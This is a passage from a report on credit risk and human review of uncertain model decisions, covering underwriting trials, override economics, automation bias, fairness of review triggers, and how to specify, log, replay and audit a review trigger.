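Sending doubtful cases to people makes sense only if people decide them better than the model would. The largest randomised trial of loan underwriting provides evidence against the argument by HIIG, a Berlin research institute, that human judgement is indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases.

### Underwriters and machines on difficult loans

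*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied a large US car lender that randomly sent each application either to its underwriters or to a system that decided alone. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans. The system's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the underwriters' loans, and their default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower.

The machine's lead was widest on the loans that a trigger would probably flag. Among the quarter of borrowers with the lowest credit scores, its profit margin was 4.1 percentage points higher than the underwriters', compared with 1.9 points among the quarter with the highest scores. Its lead also grew with a loan's complexity, which Jansen and colleagues defined as the expected size of the error in predicting default, a measure close to an uncertainty signal. The published version of *Rise of the Machines* adds that people and the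 machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans.

Part of the gap came from incentives. The underwriters were competing with other lenders for each loan, and they charged interest rates about 0.44 percentage points lower than the machine did. The lender restricted loans above 125% of a car's value, and underwriters were especially willing to lend to risky borrowers just below that limit. After three years, the machine's loans just below the limit had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans there. The underwriters and the machine worked separately in the trial, so it didn't test whether reviews help. To learn that, a lender would have to randomly split its flagged cases between its underwriters and the model.

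Human underwriters did better than automated systems when conditions changed suddenly. Some US car lenders automate many more decisions above certain credit scores, so Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, compared borrowers just above and just below those scores. Automated and human-underwritten loans defaulted at similar rates before the COVID-19 pandemic, but the automated loans defaulted more often after it began. In a separate comparison between lenders, the rise in defaults at fully automated lenders was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the car's value.

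Khoei attributes the difference to underwriters' ability to respond to news such as expected layoffs. Underwriters also lent less, for shorter periods, while the automated systems' lending changed little. A lender could have made the same change to all its loans without reviewing any individually, so the result doesn't establish that underwriters were better at telling good borrowers from bad. Lenders also couldn't move many applications to manual review, because their underwriters had little time to spare.

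### Loan officers who can change the model's terms

Reviewers usually start from the model's recommendation. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese small-business lender that fully automated its decisions in 2021 and brought loan officers back in 2023. The model recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

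The researchers compared the profit on 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the same loans would have earned on the model's terms. The officers' terms earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, while the model's would have earned an estimated 12,109 yuan. The gain of about 1,000 yuan per loan has to cover the cost of the officers' time, and their changes reduced profit on about 43% of loans.

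Most of the gain came from lending more. The officers' credit lines were 27% larger on average than the model's, with lower interest rates and longer repayment periods. Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers would have been equally likely to default under the officers' terms or the model's. They couldn't test whether officers prevented defaults, because the lender eventually recovered the principal on nearly all its loans, sometimes after contacting a borrower's relatives. The study therefore shows that officers could make loans more profitable, but not that they judged risk better than the model.

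It is more informative about when officers help. The table converts its estimates into yuan per 100 yuan lent. For comparison, the officers contributed an average of 0.2 yuan per 100 yuan lent.

| Circumstance | How the researchers recognised it | Associated change in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| New information from the interview | Longer notes, or notes on business prospects, family support, lawsuits or referrals | 0.2 to 0.5 higher |
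| Conflicting incentives | Officer and borrower from the same town, sales staff in remote areas, or an officer behind colleagues on approvals | 0.6 to 1.0 lower |
| Distrust of the model, or tiredness | Complex loans, requests for data the model had already used, peak hours, or days near holidays | 0.2 to 1.5 lower |

Counting complex loans as a sign of distrust is questionable, because officers may be worse at them, as the car lender's underwriters were. But both studies suggest that difficulty alone is a poor reason to involve a person. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began to include loan quality explicitly in officers' performance reviews. After that, new information added more value and conflicting incentives did less harm, but distrust and tiredness did more harm.

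### New information or a second opinion

A reviewer can find new information or judge the same file differently. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) separated the two in a radiology experiment, and found that giving radiologists an AI model's predictions did not improve their performance on average, while giving them more information about the patient did.

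The evidence from lending is less clear. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company that supplies credit scores to firms that sell goods on credit. They randomly gave half of these firms a slider for adjusting the score. According to Chen and colleagues, the firms with the slider reduced their credit risk more. A published discussion, *Technology is changing lending*, suggests that the slider may have helped by drawing attention to the score, rather than by letting firms use private knowledge of their customers. Adjustments were nearly three times as large for new customers as for long-standing ones, whom the firms should have known better.

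Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a field experiment at an Asian microloan company. Staff made better approval decisions when they had both extensive information about the applicant and the machine's explanation of its assessment. The combination also reduced gender bias. This supports giving reviewers more than the score, but the extra information did not necessarily include facts that the model lacked.

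People can also use their judgement to change a model's rules instead of its individual decisions. Gadzinski and Castello (2022), in *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions*, used data on 4,445 short-term UK loans to build a simple decision tree. They reordered its questions and added two more after studying charts from an ensemble of neural networks. Accuracy rose from 72.6% to 76.6%, but the share of defaulters the tree caught fell from 63.5% to 41.9%. If a default costs ten times as much as turning away a good borrower, the edited tree would cost the lender about 40% more than the original. No reviewer decided any cases, so the experiment did not test how well people handle flagged applications.

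Human judgement on the same file has a poor record in bail decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. This is not evidence about lenders, although *Unequal Uncertainty* cites it as such, but bail judges and underwriters both have to predict what someone will do.

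Insurance claims differ from loans because the file and the policy often contain the answer. On *InsClaimBench*'s synthetic claims, human experts made the right payout decision about 97% of the time, compared with about 80% for the best models. A second opinion is therefore more promising for claims than for loans, where lenders should mainly use reviews to obtain new facts.

### When an override pays

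Overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are right. If *q* is the share that are right, every 100 overrides change the number of errors by 100 × (1 − 2*q*). In the earlier example, reviewers corrected 90 wrong decisions and reversed 120 correct ones, so 43% of their overrides were right and they added a net 30 errors.

For a lender, the break-even point depends on the direction of the override. Suppose again that a default costs 10 and turning away a good borrower costs 1. An underwriter who approves someone the model would have declined saves 1 if she repays and loses 10 if she defaults, so at least 10 in 11 such borrowers (91%) must repay for these overrides to break even. An underwriter who declines someone the model would have approved saves 10 if she would have defaulted and loses 1 if she would have repaid, so these overrides break even if just 1 in 11 of the borrowers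 would have defaulted.

Reviewers who override refusals can lose the lender money even when 80% of those borrowers repay. For every 100 of these loans, the lender saves 80 units on the good borrowers and loses 200 on the defaulters. Decisions to refuse loans the model approved are harder to assess, because the lender never sees how those loans would have performed.

Luck also makes it hard to compare underwriters. At the break-even rate, 50 overridden refusals would produce between four and five defaults on average, but two or seven would not be surprising. Hullman and colleagues make the general point that a decision can be reasonable on the information available and still turn out badly. To draw firm conclusions, a lender would need several hundred overrides or would have to combine underwriters' results.

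In a loan experiment, overrides worked best when people made few unnecessary ones. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) studied loan evaluators working with an already accurate algorithm in *The Power of Disagreement*. Lu explained in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gains came from a small number of cases where evaluators corrected the algorithm's mistakes. Disagreeing too often made decisions worse. The corrections mostly prevented wrongful refusals, without significantly increasing approvals of people who later defaulted.

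### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act mentions it explicitly, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses. It may be a reasonable response to a good model. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) sets out a formal model in which people have less reason to pay attention as an AI system improves, so a better system can produce worse results when combined with a person. A trigger may help by sending reviewers only cases where mistakes are more common. But if the model is still right in 82% of flagged cases, as in the earlier example with a 20% review rate, a reviewer who approves everything will usually look competent.

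Reviewers can also pass on a model's bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who followed advice from a discriminatory AI system as often as advice from a fair one. Human oversight was therefore no substitute for fixing the model. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair system reduced gender bias in the professionals' hiring and lending decisions but did not remove it.

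Algorithm aversion is the opposite problem: people reject a model's output when using it would improve their decisions. One officer at the Chinese lender told Chen and colleagues that, after more than ten years in the job, "we have better judgement than the model". *Managers versus Machines* (2022) describes a 2020 study by Carter and Hersh in which most managers at a large bank did not change their beliefs about loan performance after seeing a model's findings.

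*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised field experiment in college admissions in which arbitrary variation in a model's predictions barely affected experts' decisions. This is reassuring if it means that an applicant's outcome doesn't depend on which of several equally good models the college happened to choose, but reviewers who ignored the model completely would produce the same result. A lender should therefore also check that its underwriters respond to differences in PD that do carry information.

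An agreement rate can't distinguish these problems either. A reviewer who agrees with the model 95% of the time may be careless, or the model may be right 95% of the time. It is more useful to compare how often the reviewer disagrees when the model is wrong with how often she disagrees when it is right.

### What to show a reviewer, and when

A lender can show the reviewer the PD, a prediction set, or no output. Hullman and colleagues point out that a calibrated probability is easy to turn into a decision, whereas a prediction set doesn't indicate which of its outcomes is more likely. In the earlier example with separate limits for each outcome, applicants with PDs of 5% and 13% both got a set containing "repays" and "defaults". An underwriter who saw only the sets could not tell the two applicants apart, although the first applicant's PD is below the 10% cutoff and the second's is above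 it.

Prediction sets can also encourage excessive caution. Hullman and colleagues cite work showing that they suit people who want to do as well as possible in the worst case. Suppose a default costs 10 and a wrongful refusal costs 1. If an applicant's set contains both repayment and default, approving her could cost as much as 10, while declining her could cost at most 1. An underwriter who reasoned this way would decline every applicant flagged for having both outcomes in the set.

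A confidence figure gives more detail, but it may be least reliable when the reviewer needs it most. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. Each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence figures and explanations, and then gave a final answer. When people and AI disagreed, choosing by the AI's stated confidence was barely better than guessing.

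The teams and AI did better together than either did alone, but the teams often kept their first answer when they should have changed it. If one of the two AI systems repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. Showing underwriters how each model in an ensemble voted could therefore reinforce their mistakes, because after a split vote at least one model supports whatever they already believe. It would be more useful to show them the range of PDs and the reasons for the difference.

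Explanations have mixed effects. Much of the research that *Unequal Uncertainty* reviews found that explanations make people more willing to accept a model's output, whether or not it is correct. In the trivia tournaments, explanations that cited specific clues helped teams abandon wrong answers, but superficial features such as quotations also swayed people. In Wang and colleagues' loan experiment, evaluators who saw the algorithm's main reasons did not disagree with it much more often, but their overrides were better targeted. They could see when the reasons contradicted each other or did not fit the case. An explanation is therefore more likely to help if the reviewer can check it against the file.

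The two loan experiments, by Wang and colleagues and by Lu and Zhang, varied explanations and the amount of information, not confidence figures or prediction sets. The evidence on confidence figures comes from trivia. With that caution, a lender could try showing an underwriter the following, in this order:

1. The full file and the reason for the flag, stated as a question to investigate. For example, "Her income varies by season, and few past borrowers had similar incomes. Can her accounts show whether she can make payments all year?"
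2. A request for a provisional decision, once she has gathered any missing facts.
3. The model's PD, the cutoff, the range across the ensemble and the main reasons for the estimate.
4. A request for a final decision, with a short reason if it differs from either the provisional decision or the model's.

Withholding the PD until the third step keeps it from influencing what the underwriter looks for, and comparing her provisional and final decisions shows whether seeing the model's output helps or harms her. But this order takes longer, and she may defend her first answer, as the trivia teams did. A fraud analyst with six minutes per payment probably needs everything at once. The lender can test the order by randomly showing some underwriters the PD first and comparing the results.

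### Who gets flagged

Some groups of customers are more likely to have short, incomplete or unusual records. Recent immigrants may have no local credit history, and past discrimination may have left a lender with few loans to members of a minority. *Unequal Uncertainty* argues that such applicants tend to get more uncertain predictions, so a rule that treats every file alike will send more of them to review.

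Signals differ in why they flag some groups more often. *Unequal Uncertainty* assumes a trigger based on the entropy of the predicted probability, which is higher for a PD of 20% than for one of 5%. An entropy limit would therefore flag a group with PDs around the higher figure more often, even if the lender had decades of data on both groups. Disagreement within an ensemble, or distance from past borrowers, comes closer to detecting thin data. A lender that finds it reviews one group more often should first check whether the group's records are thin, its risk is higher or the model is badly calibrated for it.

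A review can help or harm an applicant, depending on what the model would have decided. Suppose a lender flags 300 of 1,000 applicants with short credit histories and 100 of 1,000 with long ones. This table shows an invented outcome for the 300.

| Automatic decision | Applicants | Approved after review | Declined after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 200 | 170 | 30 |
| Decline | 100 | 40 | 60 |

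The reviews increase the number of approvals by 10, so the lender could truthfully report that they helped people with short histories. But 170 people waited, and perhaps sent in extra documents, for a loan they would otherwise have got at once. Another 30 lost a loan, some of them rightly. The review gave a second chance to the 100 people the model would have declined, but 60 of them waited and were still refused. The total number of approvals doesn't show these effects, so a lender should record loans gained, loans lost and waiting times separately for each group.

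A lender can reduce the burden of review by sending reviewers only the cases in which new information could change the decision, and by asking for one document that would settle the question instead of a standard bundle. It could also approve part of the loan immediately when the model predicts with high confidence that the applicant can afford a smaller amount.

### Abstention or selective friction

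*Unequal Uncertainty* compares two ways to handle uncertain predictions. Selective abstention withholds the prediction, so the person decides without it. Selective friction shows the person the prediction with a yellow flag warning that it is uncertain. The paper argues that friction is easier to defend under the UK's Equality Act 2010.

The Act distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and a lender cannot justify it, with narrow exceptions. According to the paper, neither method is likely to count as direct discrimination, because uncertainty also depends on data quality and the model's fit, and is not a close enough proxy for group membership.

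Indirect discrimination is the more serious risk. A court would ask whether the lender applies a rule to everyone, whether the rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, and whether it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. An uncertainty limit applies to everyone, and under abstention the groups it flags more often get a slower and less consistent process. Reducing mistakes is a legitimate aim, but the lender would have to show that abstention achieves it and that less harmful alternatives would not. The paper suggests recalibrating the model, setting different limits for different groups, or using friction.

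Friction is easier to defend because the prediction remains available and everyone goes through the same process. It can still be unlawful if the flags lead to biased decisions. The paper's greatest concern is that the model will tentatively predict that an applicant is low-risk and the lender's employee will refuse her anyway, perhaps out of prejudice or because the employee takes the flag as a bad sign. A lender that found such a pattern might have to improve the warning, train its staff or require written reasons.

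The argument about withholding predictions is convincing, but it assumes that a person decides every case. With a review trigger, the model decides the confident cases alone, so flagged applicants go through a different and slower process even if the reviewer sees the prediction. Friction therefore solves only part of the problem for an automated lender. The paper covers only UK law, and it notes that nobody has established whether friction leads to better decisions. Showing the prediction only after the reviewer has made a provisional decision would give her a chance to think independently and still let her use it.

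### When average accuracy rises but one group does worse

Abstention can reduce the average error rate and still leave some customers worse off. *Unequal Uncertainty* cites research in which abstention widened accuracy gaps between groups and sometimes reduced accuracy for the group that was already worst off. The invented figures below show how this can happen.

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
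|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors if the model decides every case | 450 (5.0%) | 120 (12.0%) | 570 (5.7%) |
| Cases sent to review | 900 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Model errors among reviewed cases | 225 | 30 | 255 |
| Errors among automated cases | 225 (2.8%) | 90 (12.9%) | 315 (3.6%) |

The signal works well for the larger group, finding 25 errors per 100 reviews. For the smaller group it finds only 10, fewer than the 12 that random selection would find, because the model is often confident and wrong about its members. The lender reviews the smaller group three times as often, but the group's automated decisions still become less accurate.

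A milder version appears in real mortgage data. In Cooper and colleagues' experiment on New York records, abstention reduced false negative rates both for Hispanic or Latino applicants and for everyone else, but widened the gap between them from 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points. A wider gap is not inevitable, since the same researchers found no significant differences between groups in the South German Credit dataset after ensembling and abstention.

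The lender can calibrate the model and set the review limit separately for each group. This works if the signal ranks cases correctly within each group but its scale differs between groups. It would not work for the smaller group in the table, because that group's flagged cases contain fewer errors than average. That group needs better data or a different signal, such as how much an applicant differs from past borrowers. Equalising error rates may also require more reviews of a group that the lender already reviews too often, so the lender has to decide how much extra delay to accept for fewer errors.

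The law limits this remedy. A review limit that depended on race or sex could be direct discrimination in the UK, and US fair lending law forbids lenders from using these characteristics in their models. A lender can instead set separate limits for short and long credit histories, if it can justify any effect on protected groups. Those limits may miss the problem if two groups have equally long histories but the model is less accurate for one of them. Even to detect this, the lender needs some information about who belongs to which group.

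*Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi, 2021) proposes equalising error rates only among people on whom equally accurate models disagree. In one synthetic example, two models were both 80% accurate but disagreed about 29% of people. One model's false positive rate was 32 percentage points higher for the first group than for the second, and the other's was 25 points lower. Forcing a single model to have equal false positive rates for both groups reduced accuracy to 68%, partly by changing decisions about people whose cases were clear. The paper's method instead chooses between the models at random for each person, with probabilities that balance the groups' errors in the disputed cases.

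The method uses a lottery only for cases on which the models disagree, but it assumes that when all the models agree, any errors are due to chance. Selective labels can make that assumption false, because every model may lack data on the same kind of applicant. A lender would also struggle to explain to an applicant that it had refused her loan by lottery. It could send the disputed cases to underwriters instead, but would then need to check whether their decisions were fairer than the lottery's.

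## Specifying, logging and auditing a trigger

Eighteen months after a refusal, a customer may ask why no underwriter looked at her application. By then the lender may have retrained its models and changed its review limit. It can still reconstruct the decision if it wrote down its rule in advance and stored the numbers the rule used. An auditor needs the same records to test whether the trigger finds errors and whether reviewers correct them.

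### A written specification

The specification below is for the earlier lender that earns £300 on each repaid loan and loses £2,700 on each default. Its signal is the last column of the earlier table of five applicants, the average gain from learning which of five PDs is right:

signal = (1/5) × Σ max(0, 300 − 3,000*p*ᵢ) − max(0, 300 − 3,000*p̄*)

Here *p*ᵢ is one model's PD and *p̄* is the average of the five. For applicant E in that table, with PDs of 2%, 3%, 4%, 20% and 26%, the signal is (240 + 210 + 180)/5 − 0, or £126.

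| Entry | Example | Why someone repeating the decision needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find applications whose outcome depends on the choice of model and where an underwriter could learn more | Separates a failure of the trigger from a case it was never meant to catch |
| Cases covered | Online applications for personal loans of £1,000 to £10,000 that pass identity and affordability checks | Settles whether the rule applied to this application |
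| Signal | The formula above, including the £300 and £2,700 | The same PDs give another signal if profit or loss changes |
| Ensemble | Five boosted-tree models, version 3.2, with their files, seeds and calibration | A retrained model gives different PDs |
| Limit | Review at £80 or more | Determines the route |
| Reason for the limit | A review costs £40, and reviewers in a pilot captured half the possible gain | Lets a successor recalculate the limit |
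| Action | An underwriter reviews the file, highest signal first | Sets out what should have happened next |
| Time limit | Two working days, then the automatic decision | Explains a flagged case that nobody reviewed |
| Missing signal | Review the case if any model fails | Separates a computer fault from a low signal |
| Owner | The head of credit risk, who does not manage the review team | Identifies who could approve an exception |
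| Conditions for change | The owner and an independent validator approve each change after a test on three months of past cases | Gives every version a start and end date |

Changing the profit and loss figures can change who gets a review, but they are easy to leave out because they look like business assumptions. If the lender cuts its interest rates and earns £200 on a repaid loan instead of £300, Applicant E's signal falls to £68 and she no longer gets a review, even though the models and the limit are unchanged.

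The entry for a missing signal prevents a less visible mistake. If four of the five models crash, the remaining model's output has nothing to be compared with, and a carelessly written program will record zero disagreement and decide the case automatically.

The reason for the limit matters most when someone wants to change it. If reviewers start capturing two-thirds of the possible gain, a review breaks even at £60, so the lender should review more cases. A successor who knows only that the limit is £80 can't tell whether it came from this calculation or from the number of underwriters employed at the time. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* similarly advises banks to begin a model's development with a clear statement of purpose.

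### What the log should hold

The specification describes the rule, and the decision log records what happened to each case under it. Applicant E's entry might look like this.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Case and time | Application 48213, 3 March 2025, 10:42 |
| Input snapshot | Her answers and the credit report exactly as the models received them |
| Versions | Specification 1.4, ensemble 3.2 |
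| Each model's PD | 2%, 3%, 4%, 20%, 26% |
| Automatic decision | Decline (average PD 11%) |
| Signal | £126 |
| Limit in force | £80 |
| Route | Review, because the signal exceeded the limit |
| What the reviewer saw | The file and a question about seasonal income at 11:05, the PDs at 11:21 |
| Decision and reason | Approve, before and after seeing the PDs; her accounts cover the payments all year |
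| Reviewer and time taken | Underwriter 17, 24 minutes |
| Later outcome | No missed payments after 12 months (added March 2026) |

The log must record each model's output because the signal can't be recalculated from the average. With all five outputs, an auditor can also work out which past cases would have been selected for review under a different limit or a different signal, such as the vote split.

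*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) recommends storing the limit and the final route with every prediction, because a later reader has to reconstruct the policy as well as the score. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined a security filter that had not logged the score it used, so the researchers had to infer the review limit from clusters in a related score.

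Unflagged cases need the same fields, apart from those about the reviewer. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) offers a detailed template with three levels of record. The lightest holds little more than an identifier, the type of decision, its result, the time and whether a person overrode it. If a lender used that level for routine approvals, an auditor could not recompute their signals, and storing the five extra numbers per application costs almost nothing.

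Solozobov also requires the name and reasons of anyone who makes a decision, even when that person doesn't override a model. This is sensible for flagged cases, because if underwriters had to explain only their overrides, agreeing with the model would always be less work.

*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) presents a prototype of an auditable credit file. It keeps the model's output, the relevant passages of lending policy and statistics about the loan portfolio in separate parts, so that a reviewer does not mistake generated text for a prediction or a policy. The system stores the model, data preparation, calibration and cutoff as separate files and reloads them to check that it can reproduce its results. It also keeps the probability of default (PD) from before and after calibration. In the paper's example, the applicant's PD was 90% before calibration and 61% after, and the 23% cutoff applies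 only to the calibrated figure.

Tiwari tested the complete workflow on that one applicant, checking that the expected parts were present and correctly connected. The software can assemble such a file, but its failure rate over thousands of applications is unknown. The file also has no uncertainty signal and no place for the reviewer's decision or the later outcome. A lender would have to add these to audit a trigger.

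### Privacy and tampering

A full input snapshot contains a customer's income, debts and perhaps her bank statements. Solozobov suggests logging a hash of each personal value instead of the value itself. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and any change to the data changes the code. It can prove that a stored income of £24,600 is the original figure, but a credit model can't use it as an input. A lender that wants to replay decisions therefore has to keep the real values too, preferably encrypted, separate from the log and accessible to few people.

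Hashes also make tampering visible. If each record includes the hash of the one before it, editing an old record breaks the chain from that point on. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested such a log with 2,000 random alterations, including deleted and reordered records, and the check caught all of them. Hashing added only tens of microseconds per event, which is fast enough even for card payments.

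An administrator with full control could still rewrite the entire log and recalculate every hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out that only a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere would expose this. *Mandato* (2026) proposes sealed, timestamped checkpoints that let an auditor verify the log without trusting the firm that runs it. Neither method can detect a record that was false when entered or a case that never reached the log. To check for missing cases, the lender should compare the number of log entries with the number of applications in its lending system.

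A firm may need to delete personal data from a log that must otherwise stay unaltered. The design in *aiAuthZ* allows this by calculating the hash chain from digests of the content, so the firm can erase the encrypted details of an old case and still verify the chain. Outcomes that arrive later go into new records linked to the original, as Solozobov recommends, because adding them to the old record would change its hash.

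The retention period needs to be long enough for the outcome to appear. If the lender deletes snapshots after six months, it cannot replay the decision on a loan that defaults in its second year. Legal minimums may not help much. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act makes banks' logging duty part of their financial record-keeping, which was not designed for tracing causes.

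Changes to the rule belong in the same protected log. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a bank investigating bad mortgage advice from its chatbot. The bank needs to know which version and settings were in use and who approved any emergency fix, but firms often scatter this information across configuration files, software logs and emails. The paper recommends recording approvals and waivers alongside the technical changes they authorised.

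### Replaying past decisions

The simplest audit test is to rerun old cases. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) defines a replay as a rerun under a stated configuration, followed by a comparison with the stored records. For applicant E, the auditor loads ensemble 3.2, runs it on the input snapshot, and compares the five PDs, the signal and the route with those in the log.

The first mismatch between the replay and the log helps to locate the fault. If the PDs differ, the lender probably logged the wrong model version or an incomplete snapshot. If the PDs match but the signal doesn't, someone may have changed the profit figures. If only the route differs, either the limit in force was not the one logged or a staff member moved the case by hand. Ordinary credit models are fast enough for the lender to replay every case instead of a sample.

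The records also have to be linked. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this on 44 runs of a system that develops trading strategies, with a language model as the auditor. All 44 decisions could be replayed when the files were organised by step, but none could be when the same files were in no particular order or when only the final files were available.

A language model's decisions are harder to reproduce than a credit model's. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) ran 32 financial cases five times each on a model running on the researchers' own computer. With the version fixed and the randomness setting at zero, all five runs of each case gave the same action. With neither that setting nor a seed specified, reproducibility fell to 83% for a single agent and 74% for a team of ten. On outside providers' models, even the tightest available controls did not guarantee the same result.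 *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) adds that providers update hosted models without notice, so the version a firm validated may not be the one it is using.

An insurer with a hosted model can still replay part of the decision. If it stored the model's five answers, it can recount the votes and reapply the limit exactly, even though it can't obtain the same five answers again. It can then rerun the model separately and report how often the result changes, but it needs to decide beforehand which changes count. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) treats a changed number or source as a factual difference, so by that rule the insurer would count a new repair estimate but ignore new wording for the same amount. Asking the model to explain a mismatch can't replace these checks, because *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites evidence that models' explanations did not match what drove their answers.

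A perfect replay shows that the records are complete and that the lender followed its rule. The rule may still be bad.

### Sampling cases that nobody reviewed

To find out what the trigger misses, the lender has to check cases the trigger didn't flag. An error has to be something the checker can establish at the time of the check, such as a misread income, a debt counted twice or a breach of lending policy. A later default isn't enough to show an error, because among 300 approved borrowers who each have an accurately estimated 4% probability of default, about 12 will default even if the lender made no mistakes.

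A lender that checks 300 random unflagged cases and finds no errors can put the 95% upper bound on the error rate among unflagged cases at about 1%. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in the sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% when *p* is 1%. One error raises the bound to 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%. To get the bound down to 0.1%, the lender would need almost 3,000 cases without an error.

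The result is weaker than it sounds:

- An error rate just under 1% would still mean up to 90 mistakes among 9,000 automated decisions.
- If 5% of unflagged applicants are recent immigrants, the sample contains about 15 of them. Finding no errors among 15 people puts the upper bound for that group at 18%.
- If checkers notice only half of the errors, the bound for the whole sample doubles to about 2%.
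- A lender with a true error rate of 1% that repeats the test every month has a 45% chance of at least one spotless month in a year, so it should report every month's result.

The sample also covers only past decisions, and Deng proves that past checks can't guarantee the current error rate without some assumption about how fast it can change. If the lender wants to show that the rate is below 1% today and assumes it has risen by at most half a percentage point since the checks, the sample has to show a rate below 0.5%. That takes 598 cases without an error instead of 299.

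Deng gives an example of how to record such evidence for online payments. The record lists 6,643 checks, which were 15 days old on average and included 85 errors, along with an upper bound of 1.906% and a limit of 2%. On that basis, the system automatically approved 2,777 payments, of which 41 (1.48%) later proved fraudulent. A reader of the record can see that the bound was close to the limit and that the calculation made no allowance for change since the checks.

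The lender can use the same method to compare flagged and unflagged cases. It should mix the two and hide the flags from the checkers, who might otherwise find more errors in flagged files only because they look harder at them. Suppose they find errors in 45 of 300 flagged cases and 6 of 300 unflagged ones. Errors are more than seven times as common among the flagged cases, so the signal is clearly working. But if the lender flagged 1,000 of 10,000 applications, these rates imply about 150 errors among the flagged cases and 180 among the rest, so most of the errors are in applications that nobody reviews.

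An authorised auditor can measure review rates by group without checkers, by linking the log to group data that underwriters cannot see. The auditor should allow for chance. If the lender reviews 10% of all applicants, a group of 200 would typically have between 12 and 28 reviews by chance, so 30 would justify a closer look at the cause.

### Reviewers who always agree

A reviewer who agrees with every automatic decision may have had an easy run of cases, and the lender can use the log to estimate how likely that is. In the earlier example with a 20% review rate, the model was wrong in 18% of flagged cases, so a reviewer who corrected half of its mistakes would override at least 9% of decisions. The chance that she would agree 20 times in a row is about 15%, and the chance of 50 times in a row is under 1%. The calculation works only if the lender assigns cases at random, since a reviewer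 who specialises in simple files will have less to correct.

Review times are also useful. An underwriter who spends 40 seconds on a file with six months of bank statements has not read them. The record of what she saw shows whether she opened the documents before or after she decided, which an agreement rate can't show.

The most direct way to test reviewers is to give them cases with a known mistake. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information to check whether reviewers' input is meaningful. A lender could copy a closed file, change the income so that it contradicts the payslips, and see which reviewers notice. It should use copies so that the test doesn't delay or deny a real applicant's loan.

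The ICO also advises firms to give reviewers a manageable caseload and to have a way of reviewing decisions again if a reviewer turns out to be unreliable. To do this, the lender must log who made each decision. An underwriter may also score poorly on planted cases because she has too many cases to review, so the lender should compare her scores on quiet and busy days before judging her work.

### Limits moved to clear a queue

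A manager with too many cases waiting can clear the queue by raising the uncertainty limit that triggers review. U.S. Bank did something similar with its money-laundering alerts, according to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from FinCEN, the US Treasury agency that enforces rules on reporting suspicious transactions. The bank's software compared transactions with 22 sets of rules, and the bank capped the number of alerts from the six that produced the most. It had about 30 investigators, and one employee noted that the number of alerts they worked was increasingly based "solely on staffing levels".

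To test for this problem, the bank's investigators regularly reviewed a sample of alerts just below the limits. In November 2011, staff concluded that about half of the transactions checked this way over the past year had led to a report of suspicious activity. Some employees wanted to lower the limits, but the bank instead stopped the testing in April 2012.

When the bank later reviewed part of the period, it filed 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of suspicious activity that its alert limits and related rules had hidden. FinCEN imposed a $185 million penalty on the bank for these and other failures. It separately announced a $450,000 fine against the bank's former chief operational risk officer for failing to prevent the violations. The alerts concerned suspicious behaviour, not a model's uncertainty, but a lender with a review queue faces the same temptation to limit how many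 cases are flagged.

A lender needs to sample cases just below the limit to check whether the limit is in the right place, and to sample from all unflagged cases to estimate how many errors get through in total. The owner of the review budget shouldn't be able to cancel either sample.

The auditor can also use the log to apply the approved limit to every stored signal and list the cases that should have gone to review but didn't. Suppose the approved limit is £80, and on a day with 160 cases waiting, 37 applications with signals between £80 and £110 received automatic decisions. Someone probably raised the limit to £110 for the day. This can be acceptable, because a limit that rises with the backlog can be the cheapest rule, as the earlier queueing studies found. But the lender has to write that rule into the specification in advance, and the log has to contain evidence that the lender followed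 it.

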